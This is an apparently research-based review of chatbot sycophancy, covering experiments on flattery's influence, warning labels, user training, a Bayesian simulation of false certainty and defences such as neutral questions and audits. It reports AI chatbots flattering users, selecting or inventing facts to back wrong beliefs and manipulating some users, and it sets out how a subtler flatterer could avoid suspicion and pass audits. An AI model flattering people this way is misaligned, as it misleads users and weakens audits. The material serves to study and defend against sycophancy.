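People liked the chatbot less when it was more sycophantic. They found it less useful and less enjoyable, and were perhaps slightly less likely to choose it for a later conversation. But it was no less influential, and it kept them closer to their first leanings than the ordinary chatbot did.

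### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict between the experiments comes from what each team compared the flattering chatbot with.

| Experiment | Flattering chatbot compared with | Effect on people's opinion of the chatbot | Effect on what people believed or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A critical one | Better | Felt more in the right, less willing to make amends |
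| Sun and Wang, with praise | One that praised but kept to both sides | Seemed less authentic | No clear change of opinion |
| Sun and Wang, without praise | A neutral one that kept to both sides | Seemed more authentic | No clear change of opinion |
| Bo and colleagues | One that corrected mistakes | About the same | Followed much more bad advice |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, ordinary chatbot | No chatbot | No comparison possible | Moved away from their first leanings |
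| Conlon and Schwardmann, extra sycophancy | The ordinary chatbot | Worse | Stayed closer to their first leanings |

Cheng and colleagues measured the effect of a chatbot approving rather than criticising, while Conlon and Schwardmann measured the effect of consulting a typical chatbot rather than deciding alone, so both can be right. When Conlon and Schwardmann compared two chatbots, the more sycophantic one did more to confirm people's first views, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Cheng and colleagues had no group without advice, so they could not have found that talking to a typical chatbot does some good.

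The tasks may also matter. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had little attachment to their first leanings, formed a minute earlier about an unfamiliar problem, whereas Cheng and colleagues' participants wanted to know whether they had behaved well. People would rather hear that they treated a friend fairly than that their savings plan is sensible, and vanity would make them more willing to believe it. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral decisions and other kinds, but their moral decisions mostly concerned small sums and strangers, and none asked participants to judge their own past behavior.

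The replies also differed in content. Cheng and colleagues found that approving replies were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or that person's point of view. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot flattered people but still raised objections, which gave them reasons to change their minds.

The differences in how much people liked the chatbots probably have more to do with the amount of flattery. Cheng and colleagues' approving chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems did, and Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was also typical of the market. Users preferred this level of flattery to a critical chatbot in the first study and to a more flattering one in the second. This resembles the peak Wang and colleagues found for newcomers at work. The two chatbot studies measured sycophancy differently and gave people different things to discuss,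 so they can't show exactly where the peak is.

In the experiments that varied how sycophantic a chatbot was, suspicion lowered people's opinion of it only when the flattery was conspicuous, and there is no good evidence that suspicion reduced the chatbot's influence. One reason may be that a sycophantic chatbot influences people partly by leaving out objections. A user who discounts its compliments still doesn't hear those objections, and to treat their absence as a bad sign, she would need to know how many a candid adviser would have raised. Some of the Reddit users had found a practical solution, asking the chatbot what they were overlooking.

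These experiments lasted from a few minutes to an hour and a half, and people may take longer than that to become suspicious of a source. There are hints that experience helps. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leanings than people who used it less. Bo and colleagues found that sycophancy did less damage to the beliefs of frequent chatbot users, though they were no more likely to notice it. They may have learned to allow for a chatbot's agreeableness without thinking about it, or they may just ask better questions. The researchers did not assign anyone to use chatbots more often, so frequent users could differ from other people in ways unrelated to experience.

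## What changes when users are told the chatbot flatters

In most of the chatbot experiments described so far, nobody told users that the chatbot flattered, and many of them failed to notice. Telling them is an obvious remedy, and lawmakers in California and New York have considered warning labels for companion chatbots. Dickoff's experiment gives some reason to expect warnings to work, because her participants liked the evaluator much less when they knew she wanted volunteers. But those participants knew what the evaluator stood to gain, whereas a label may only tell users that the chatbot tends to flatter.

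### A banner above the conversation

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and morally acceptable. A quarter of the participants saw no label. Another quarter saw a banner throughout the chat that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." For the third group, the banner added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The last group saw that warning plus a sentence about the harm to people's relationships and well-being.

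The table gives the effect of each banner compared with no label, in standard deviations. For the last two rows, the 95% confidence interval is in brackets.

| Rating | "AI, not human" | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | No reliable change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No reliable change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | No reliable change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
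| Likelihood of using it again | No reliable change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling understood and cared for | No reliable change | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to make amends | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Telling people only that the adviser was an AI made no detectable difference. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues' label had not reliably changed how strongly people felt they were in the right. The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot less and made them less interested in using it, but did not reliably change how they saw their own conflict.

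The title's claim that labels do not shift influence goes further than these results support. Before collecting data, the researchers set 0.15 as the smallest effect that mattered. They would conclude that a label gave no meaningful protection only if its interval excluded an improvement that large. For feeling in the right, the intervals for the two explicit warnings reach 0.19 and 0.20 in the protective direction, so by the study's own rule a small benefit remains possible. The evidence against a benefit is stronger for willingness to make amends, at least for the longest warning, whose interval reaches only 0.09.

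The warnings' effects on trust and influence also differ less than they appear to. The longest warning lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 and people's sense of being right by 0.09. The first drop is statistically significant and the second is not, but they are almost the same size. Only the fall in moral trust was clearly larger. The researchers compared each rating with that of the unlabelled group, which does not test whether the warnings affected one rating more than another.

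Every participant also talked to a flattering chatbot, so the experiment cannot show how much influence the flattery had for a warning to remove. The starting point is also unknown in Cheng and colleagues' live chats, where people felt about 5.2 out of 7 in the right after approval. If these ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the warning's effect of 0.09 standard deviations is about 0.14 points. That would have undone about two-thirds of the effect of approval if approval had raised people from 5 to 5.2, but about a seventh if it had raised them from 4.2, the level after criticism.

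Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons the warnings did so little. People may use a warning when they think deliberately about the chatbot, while the flattery works through the feeling of being understood, which no banner changed. Similarly, Chan and Sengupta's shoppers corrected their opinion of a flattering shop when they thought about it deliberately, but they kept the good impression. People tend to believe that a bias affects others more than themselves, so they may not think a general warning applies to them. A warning may also make users wrongly believe they understand how the chatbot works, which can lead them to rely on it more.

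The banner also left out information that a listener in the economic models would need. A user who reads that the chatbot may agree with her when she is wrong still doesn't know how often it does so or whether it has done so this time.

Ibrahim and colleagues say their findings echo those of Marvel and Ju (2026), who found in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots caused in political discussions.

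### Training users to challenge the chatbot

A warning doesn't teach people how to resist flattery, but training could. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested training with 60 adults who had little experience of chatbots. In each task, participants ranked items by their usefulness in an imagined survival situation, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final ranking. They did two tasks before the training and two after.

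Everyone first watched a video that introduced AI literacy and warned about sycophancy. A control group of 28 then learned five general rules for writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned how to question the chatbot's agreement, for example by leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and requesting evidence.

The chatbot tended to repeat users' mistakes. Users' first rankings contained an average of 2.2 items that the experts had not chosen, and each additional wrong item was associated with about 0.26 more wrong items in the chatbot's advice. The more of a user's errors the chatbot repeated, the worse the user's final ranking was.

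Learning to question the chatbot did not reduce the share of users' errors that the chatbot repeated, but it did make the chatbot less likely to put a wrong item in exactly the same position as the user had. The odds of this were about a quarter of those expected from the control group's results (95% confidence interval 9% to 73%). The final rankings were no more accurate.

The one improvement may partly reflect chance differences between the groups at the start. On a related measure, how closely the chatbot copied the user's order of wrong items, the specially trained group began well above the control group, and unusually high scores tend to fall on their own. The experiment also cannot show the effect of a warning alone, because both groups received one.

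Koyuturk and colleagues add that some of the copying may be unrelated to pleasing the user. Language models are more likely to use words and ideas already in the conversation, so a chatbot may repeat a user's list simply because she typed it in. In that case, asking for the chatbot's ranking before showing it her own would help her more than being suspicious of its compliments.

General awareness of flattery seems not to have helped participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study of AI advice across 30 tasks either. They found no significant difference in the advice's effect between people who named flattery as a drawback of AI tools and those who did not.

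### What a perfect reasoner would do with a warning

These results could mean that people used the warnings badly or that the warnings contained too little to use. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, removed the first possibility by simulating a user who never makes a mistake in reasoning. She wants to settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and begins 50% sure. Each round of conversation has four steps:

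1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, there is a 70% chance that she says so and a 30% chance that she says the opposite.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot picks one thing to mention. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random. A flattering reply gives whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, inventing a fact if neither of the real ones will do.
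4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The chatbot does not try to convince the user of either answer. It flatters in a fixed share of its replies, which Chandra and colleagues varied from none to all in steps of 10%. At each level, they ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted those in which the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer at some point. They call this "catastrophic delusional spiraling", but a simpler term is false certainty.

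A naive user assumes every reply is impartial. Each fact she hears multiplies her odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other, so she becomes falsely certain when she has heard 12 more facts for the wrong answer than against it. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this is at most (2/3)<sup>12</sup>, or about 0.8%, because most facts point to the right answer.

Flattery creates a feedback loop. A few misleading facts make the user lean towards the wrong answer, so she states it more often, and the chatbot gives her more support for it. The naive user became falsely certain significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot, even when only 10% of replies were flattering. When all of them were, the rate reached 50%, because the replies then contain no information about the truth and she is as likely to become certain of one answer as of the other.

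Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that never invents facts. Its flattering replies give whichever of the two real facts better supports the user's opinion. At least one of the two facts will support the wrong answer 64% of the time, so the chatbot can usually find support for a wrong opinion. The table shows the rates that the model's settings imply for a naive user in conversations of unlimited length. The rates would be somewhat lower with a limit of 100 rounds.

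| Share of replies that flatter | Chatbot may invent facts | Chatbot uses only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 3% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 31% | 6% |
| 70% | 40% | 10% |
| All | 50% | 15% |

The rows for 50% and 70% matter most because the researchers cite a measurement that puts the rate for leading models in that range, though they treat it only as a rough guide. Limiting the chatbot to true statements removes most of the danger, but a naive user can still become certain of something false.

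The informed user represents someone who has read a very good warning. She knows exactly how the chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it flatters, and she starts by treating every rate as equally likely. She estimates the rate and the answer together. If the chatbot supports whatever she says, she concludes that it flatters very often and gives its replies less weight.

Suppose she is now sure that half of the chatbot's replies are flattery, and she has just stated the wrong answer. The chatbot supports right answers 80% of the time and wrong ones 70% of the time. Each supportive reply therefore multiplies her odds of being right by only 1.14 instead of 1.5, and it would take 35 in a row to make her falsely certain, compared with 12 for the naive user. A reply that contradicts her still counts in full, because flattering replies never contradict her.

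The informed user was much less likely to become falsely certain at every level of flattery, but she was not immune.

| Chatbot | Levels of flattery at which the informed user did significantly worse than with an impartial chatbot |
|---|---|
| May invent facts | 10% to 50% |
| Uses only true facts | 20% and above |

When the chatbot could invent facts, her risk began to fall once 60% or more of the replies were flattering, because she soon noticed. Flattery through selected facts is harder to detect because a truthful chatbot has to contradict her when both of its facts point the other way, which makes it look more like an honest adviser. In the example above, each supportive reply would multiply the odds by 1.38, and 15 in a row would be enough. The truthful chatbot therefore misled an informed user more effectively than the one that invented facts.

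The remaining danger is small, however. If a user reasons perfectly and has a correct picture of the chatbot, she can be 99% sure of something false in at most about 1% of conversations, however cleverly the chatbot chooses its replies. That limit is an average over all the levels of flattery she considers possible, so the rate can be higher at some levels if it is lower at others. Chandra and colleagues compare her to Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, who knows the prosecutor's strategy and still convicts innocent people. They point out that even a small increase matters at scale, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

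### What the simulation shows about people

The simulation shows that flattery can mislead people who are not vain, lazy or careless. It also shows roughly the most a warning could achieve in these conditions, a large reduction in risk. The warning in the banner experiment should have achieved less, because its readers did not know how the chatbot chose its replies. The informed user also expected about half of the replies to be flattering before she had seen any, while someone who reads that a chatbot "may" agree with them could reasonably guess one in ten.

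Chandra and colleagues do not show how often real users become falsely certain. The user in their model considers one question with one source and never asks a friend or looks anything up. She also treats every reply as new evidence, while a real user might notice that the chatbot is repeating itself. A flattering reply in the model goes against her view only when the chatbot has to tell the truth and neither of its facts supports her. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot flattered people but still raised many objections.

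Real people can also do worse than the ideal reasoner. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chat transcripts show that both eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy, yet their delusions continued. The informed user would have given the chatbot's support less weight as soon as she began to suspect sycophancy. Two cases are little evidence of how often delusions outlast suspicion, and something other than flattery may have sustained the beliefs.

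### Distrusting a flatterer and resisting one

Warnings can reduce a chatbot's influence when it argues against the user. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their opinion on housing policy or another political question, talked to a chatbot instructed to change it, and then answered again. The chatbot always argued against the participant's first position, except when that position was near the middle of the scale. Before the conversation, some participants read that chatbots can have motives beyond accuracy, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side.

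The warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by about 48%. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue, in addition to warning them, made no detectable difference. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and in the second experiment alone the general warning fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). The estimate could be too low as well as too high. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time, and the chatbot usually argued in that direction, so some of the change would have happened without the chatbot and no warning could prevent it.

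DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found a smaller effect in a survey experiment with 2,144 Americans. Each participant discussed a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. A short message saying that the chatbot was biased against the participant's party reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%. The suspicion did harm here because the chatbot was correcting a misconception. Morris's honest adviser faces the same problem when the listener suspects him of bias.

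These warnings may have worked better than the banners because people who distrust a chatbot that disagrees with them can keep the opinion they already had, while people who distrust a flatterer have to question an opinion they like. Gagne and colleagues' study of couples suggests that people discount praise more readily when believing it would have a downside for them.

Another explanation is that suspicion can only cancel what the speaker adds. Suppose a user rates how right she was in a quarrel as 5 out of 7, and the chatbot's approval raises this to 5.2. If she dismisses what it said, she goes back to 5, which is still high. To go lower, she would need a reason to see the quarrel differently, and neither the chatbot nor the banner has given her one. By contrast, when a chatbot has talked someone out of an opinion, dismissing its arguments fully restores that opinion.

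The warnings also differed in content. Orchinik and Rand wrote about motives and manipulation, while Ibrahim and colleagues described a tendency to agree. Orchinik and Rand's warning is closer to what Dickoff's participants learned about their evaluator, and it may make people more alert. Giving the same warning to users of a chatbot that agrees and users of one that argues would help separate these explanations.

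In both studies, people's stated trust was a poor guide to the chatbot's influence. Ibrahim and colleagues' warnings lowered trust in the chatbot without reliably changing what people thought of their own behaviour. Orchinik and Rand's warnings roughly halved the chatbot's influence without significantly lowering trust in generative AI in general, although that is broader than trust in the specific chatbot people used.

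A person can distrust a flatterer and still end up believing what he wanted her to believe. A manager who learns that her employee flatters everyone can stop counting his praise as evidence, but she still won't know which of her meetings were bad. To find out, she has to ask someone who will tell her, or ask him questions he can't answer with praise, such as what he would have cut.

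## Whether the limit would hold against a much more skilled flatterer

A user who distrusts a chatbot still has to work out which of its compliments are false, and this gets harder as the chatbot gets better at flattery. ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 was easy to spot. Human flatterers can be far subtler, but they have time for only a few important people. A chatbot as subtle as the best of them could flatter everybody. Researchers have so far studied only parts of this combination of subtlety and scale, so any answer involves some extrapolation.

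### What greater skill would consist of

A more skilled flatterer pleases people at least as much while showing fewer signs of flattery. Some of these skills also make people less suspicious of the flatterer, because they change what people conclude from the flatterer's record.

| Ability | What a skilled chatbot would do | Suspicion it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting praise to the person | Praise the one choice in her plan that she was unsure about | From cues, such as vague or excessive praise |
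| Agreeing without gushing | Come round to her view in a neutral tone | From cues |
| Timing its dissent | Dispute points that matter little to her | From cues, and of the source, because it no longer looks like a yes-man |
| Choosing among true facts | Mention the facts that support her and leave out the rest | From cues, because she never catches it in a falsehood |
| Patience | Move towards her views over many conversations | From cues, such as a sudden change of opinion, and of the source, because it builds a good record |

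The evidence is strongest for agreement without gushing. Sun and Wang's participants found a chatbot more authentic when it adopted their opinion in a neutral tone. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports how people rated AI replies ranging from critical to extremely sycophantic. Raters noticed an especially large step between supportive and sycophantic replies, but beyond that point the replies generally stopped seeming warmer. A chatbot that stayed at the supportive level would therefore keep most of the warmth and arouse much less suspicion.

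A chatbot can tone down its flattery without agreeing much less. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a "soft" sycophantic chatbot accepted the user's framing of a problem in 59% of its answers, compared with 72% for a "hard" one.

A chatbot can hide flattery about important work by criticizing unimportant work, even from someone who keeps count. In the small economic model, a manager who needs to be 50% sure that praise is honest tolerates flattery on up to 43% of her bad work. Suppose she produces 100 pieces of work, of which 20 matter to her, and 30% of each kind are good. A chatbot could flatter all 14 of the bad pieces that matter and only 16 of the 56 that don't. That is 30 of 70 bad pieces, which is within the limit, and half of its praise would be honest. But only 6 of its 20 compliments on the work that matters to her would be honest. She would discover this only by counting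 that work separately.

None of these abilities changes what the flatterer stands to gain. If a user doubts all of a chatbot's praise because its maker profits when she comes back, better flattery does not remove her reason for doubt.

### How skilled present systems are

The largest tests of AI's ability to influence people measure persuasion rather than flattery. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated how far they agreed with a British policy proposal, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that argued for it, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

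The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a contest of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
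| 43 of those debaters, after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who talked with AI gave about 21 pence more on average, and people who talked with a canvasser from a fundraising firm gave about 7 pence more. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a second survey, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

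These persuaders argued for positions that the researchers had assigned, whereas a flatterer starts from what the listener already thinks. Participants also did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so they had little reason to suspect the source. The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. That advantage may not carry over to flattery, because frequent compliments are one of the cues that make people suspicious.

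Listeners were hardly more likely to feel their partner had lied when a larger share of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). People know more about their own work than about public policy, so they might judge compliments better than policy claims, but they also have more reason to want the compliments to be true.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, came closer to flattery by testing whether praise and personal tailoring make an AI more persuasive. They asked 407 people in Britain to imagine a city planning a flood barrier, for which experts recommended a special budget to cover risks. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, using the same arguments with everyone. Some versions of the assistant were warm, opening with praise such as "Great question" and adding emojis. Some explained their points in terms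 of the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

The plain version lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone or tailoring alone reduced that effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, while the two together did about as well as the plain version. Tone and tailoring made no detectable difference to decisions. With each version, 54% to 60% of those who had approved the experts' budget went on to reject it.

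Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and tailoring may have revealed an intention to persuade, which would be suspicion based on cues. They did not test this explanation, and the emojis or the padding in the tailored answers could also be responsible. When they controlled for the length and readability of the answers, neither warmth nor tailoring alone had a significant effect.

Even if suspicion was the cause, this was clumsy flattery. The warm assistant chose from three stock greetings, and the tailored one announced that it was using the person's background. It also didn't know what the participant had decided, so it could not have agreed with them. A chatbot that remembers its users could tailor its answers without saying so. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine leading models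 and found that personal information made them more emotionally in tune with users, but its effect on the models' independence of judgement depended on their role. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots over time, warns that tailoring and sycophancy could strengthen each other but leaves the question to future research.

### What happens over weeks

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks, so users had more time to become suspicious of the chatbot than in a single session. Some had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest didn't use one. The researchers chose topics where approval could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

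People felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot than by the neutral one, and the difference grew over the three weeks, although neither chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Most other ratings stayed level or fell slightly. Users who were coming to see the chatbot as a flatterer would probably have felt less understood, though feeling understood is not a direct measure of trust.

The sycophantic chatbot also made users slightly less satisfied with their social lives, which they rated 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral chatbot. They spent no less time with others, but by the end they were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. The chatbot was an ordinary model, GPT-4o, instructed to be agreeable, so a more skilled flatterer might have larger effects.

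### Why the limit might fail

If flattery is limited because cues make people suspicious, a flatterer skilled enough to avoid those cues would escape the limit. People can already miss even severe sycophancy, as most of the students in Bo and colleagues' experiment did.

A chatbot also has no obvious motive, and Cheng and colleagues' participants often took its approval for fairness. It is unclear how much seeing a motive would change this, because Orchinik and Rand warned people about the motives of a chatbot that mostly argued against the user.

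A chatbot can flatter with almost no effort, but this doesn't by itself remove the limit on flattery, since people who know how easy it is can stop believing any praise. Easy flattery is dangerous when people don't know how often they are hearing it, because then neither effort nor disbelief limits it.

Most conversations with chatbots also have no bystander to doubt the praise. In April 2025, shared screenshots let other people see it, but screenshots would reveal less if the praise were tailored to each person's work, because readers would have to judge every plan to know which compliments were false. The three-week study measured satisfaction but not secrecy. In a separate experiment with 592 people, however, Ibrahim and colleagues found that those who had discussed a problem with a sycophantic chatbot felt less need to talk it through with anyone else. Flattery may therefore reduce the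 number of people who could point it out.

### Why the limit might hold

People can be suspicious of a source without noticing any cues in the flattery itself. A user who knows how often a chatbot praises bad plans can discount its praise, however well it writes. But few users know how often that happens, and brief warnings don't include this information.

Bad advice can also expose a flatterer. The warmer chatbots in the Oxford experiment had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on consequential tasks (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*). A user who checked the answers would eventually notice errors on that scale.

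Many of the things people ask about give much weaker feedback. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of the business plans an honest adviser praises succeed, compared with 30% of those a flatterer praises. A user who starts out thinking her adviser is equally likely to be either would be only 84% sure it was a flatterer after five plans it praised had failed in a row. She may never find out who was right in a quarrel with a friend. A skilled flatterer could also be accurate wherever the user can check and flatter her elsewhere, so her checks would make her trust it more.

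Rivals and auditors can cheaply collect evidence that no single user has. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested how readily 106 models agree with a user for about a dollar per model. It is less clear whether competition would then discourage flattery. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, mostly because it seemed to understand them best or was easiest to talk to. A company that offered a franker chatbot could lose those customers.

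There is decent evidence that cues to flattery can be weak and that users see no motive for it, so a much more skilled flatterer would probably escape the suspicion of people who rely on their own impressions. It would have more trouble with someone who had an outside estimate of how often it flatters, but such estimates, though they exist, seldom reach users.

### Defences that work without noticing flattery

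A user can sometimes prevent flattery by withholding the opinion a flatterer would need to know. For *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten statements. They put the questions and statements to three chatbots and had two AI models grade the answers for sycophancy. Answers to questions showed almost no sycophancy, while answers to statements scored about 24 percentage points higher on the grading scale. The more certain the user sounded, the more sycophantic the answers were.

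The researchers then had a model rewrite the user's statement as a question before answering it. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the chatbot not to be sycophantic. It worked best when a separate model did the rewriting, so the answering model never saw the user's statement. *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary for general readers, advises users to ask whether something is true rather than say they believe it. Most answers in the study scored low for sycophancy, and the researchers tested only single replies to artificial prompts, so the benefit in a long conversation is unknown.

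A question can still reveal the user's preference. Parikh asked models to confirm everyday choices, such as a name for a cat, with a yes or no. Saying "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether it was the better choice raised agreement by 24 points on average and increased it in 105 of the 106 models. Models also agreed more often when the user ended with "maybe?" than with "right?", which seems to conflict with Dubois and colleagues' finding about certainty. This may be partly because a model can honestly agree that either of two names might be better. The safest question names the options and leaves out any preference.

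Users could also hide which work is their own. Dubois and colleagues tested a weak version of this by changing "I believe" to "the user believes". This reduced sycophancy only slightly, and less than telling the chatbot not to be sycophantic did. But the chatbot could still tell whose opinion it was. Users could hide this better by submitting several plans without saying who wrote them and asking for a ranking, since praising all of them would not answer the question. This should work against even a very skilled flatterer, as long as it cannot recognise the user's plan from her style or from earlier conversations.

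Another defence is to ask a second reader who has nothing to gain from flattery. Suppose that 30% of a user's plans are good, and that a chatbot and a candid colleague both praise every good plan. The chatbot also praises 90% of the bad plans, and the colleague praises 20% of them. If only the chatbot's opinion is known, its praise should make her 32% sure that a plan is good. If the colleague praises the plan too, she should be 70% sure. This assumes that their mistakes are independent, so the colleague should see the plan before hearing the chatbot's opinion. A second chatbot with the same weakness might praise the same bad plans and add no information.

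The difficulty is getting people to ask for a second opinion. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them. A rule that someone else reads every important plan would work better than waiting until the user feels she needs another opinion, because flattery weakens that feeling.

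Audits can measure how often a model flatters, which individual users cannot observe, but a skilled or well-trained model may pass them and still flatter. Parikh found that newer models had often become less likely to agree when a user added "right?" to a question, but more likely to agree when the user stated a preference in another way. One OpenAI model agreed 28 points less often with "right?" and 48 points more often when the user had "settled on" a choice. An auditor who tested only "right?" would have concluded that the problem was solved.

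Averages can also hide flattery aimed at particular people, such as the 2% of simulated users whom Williams, Carroll and colleagues' chatbots learned to manipulate. An audit of 1,000 users from that population would include only about 20 who were manipulated. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a test that could help. The auditor gives a model no description of the user, an accurate one, or one of a very different person. If the model agrees more when the description is accurate, it is probably tailoring its agreement to the user.
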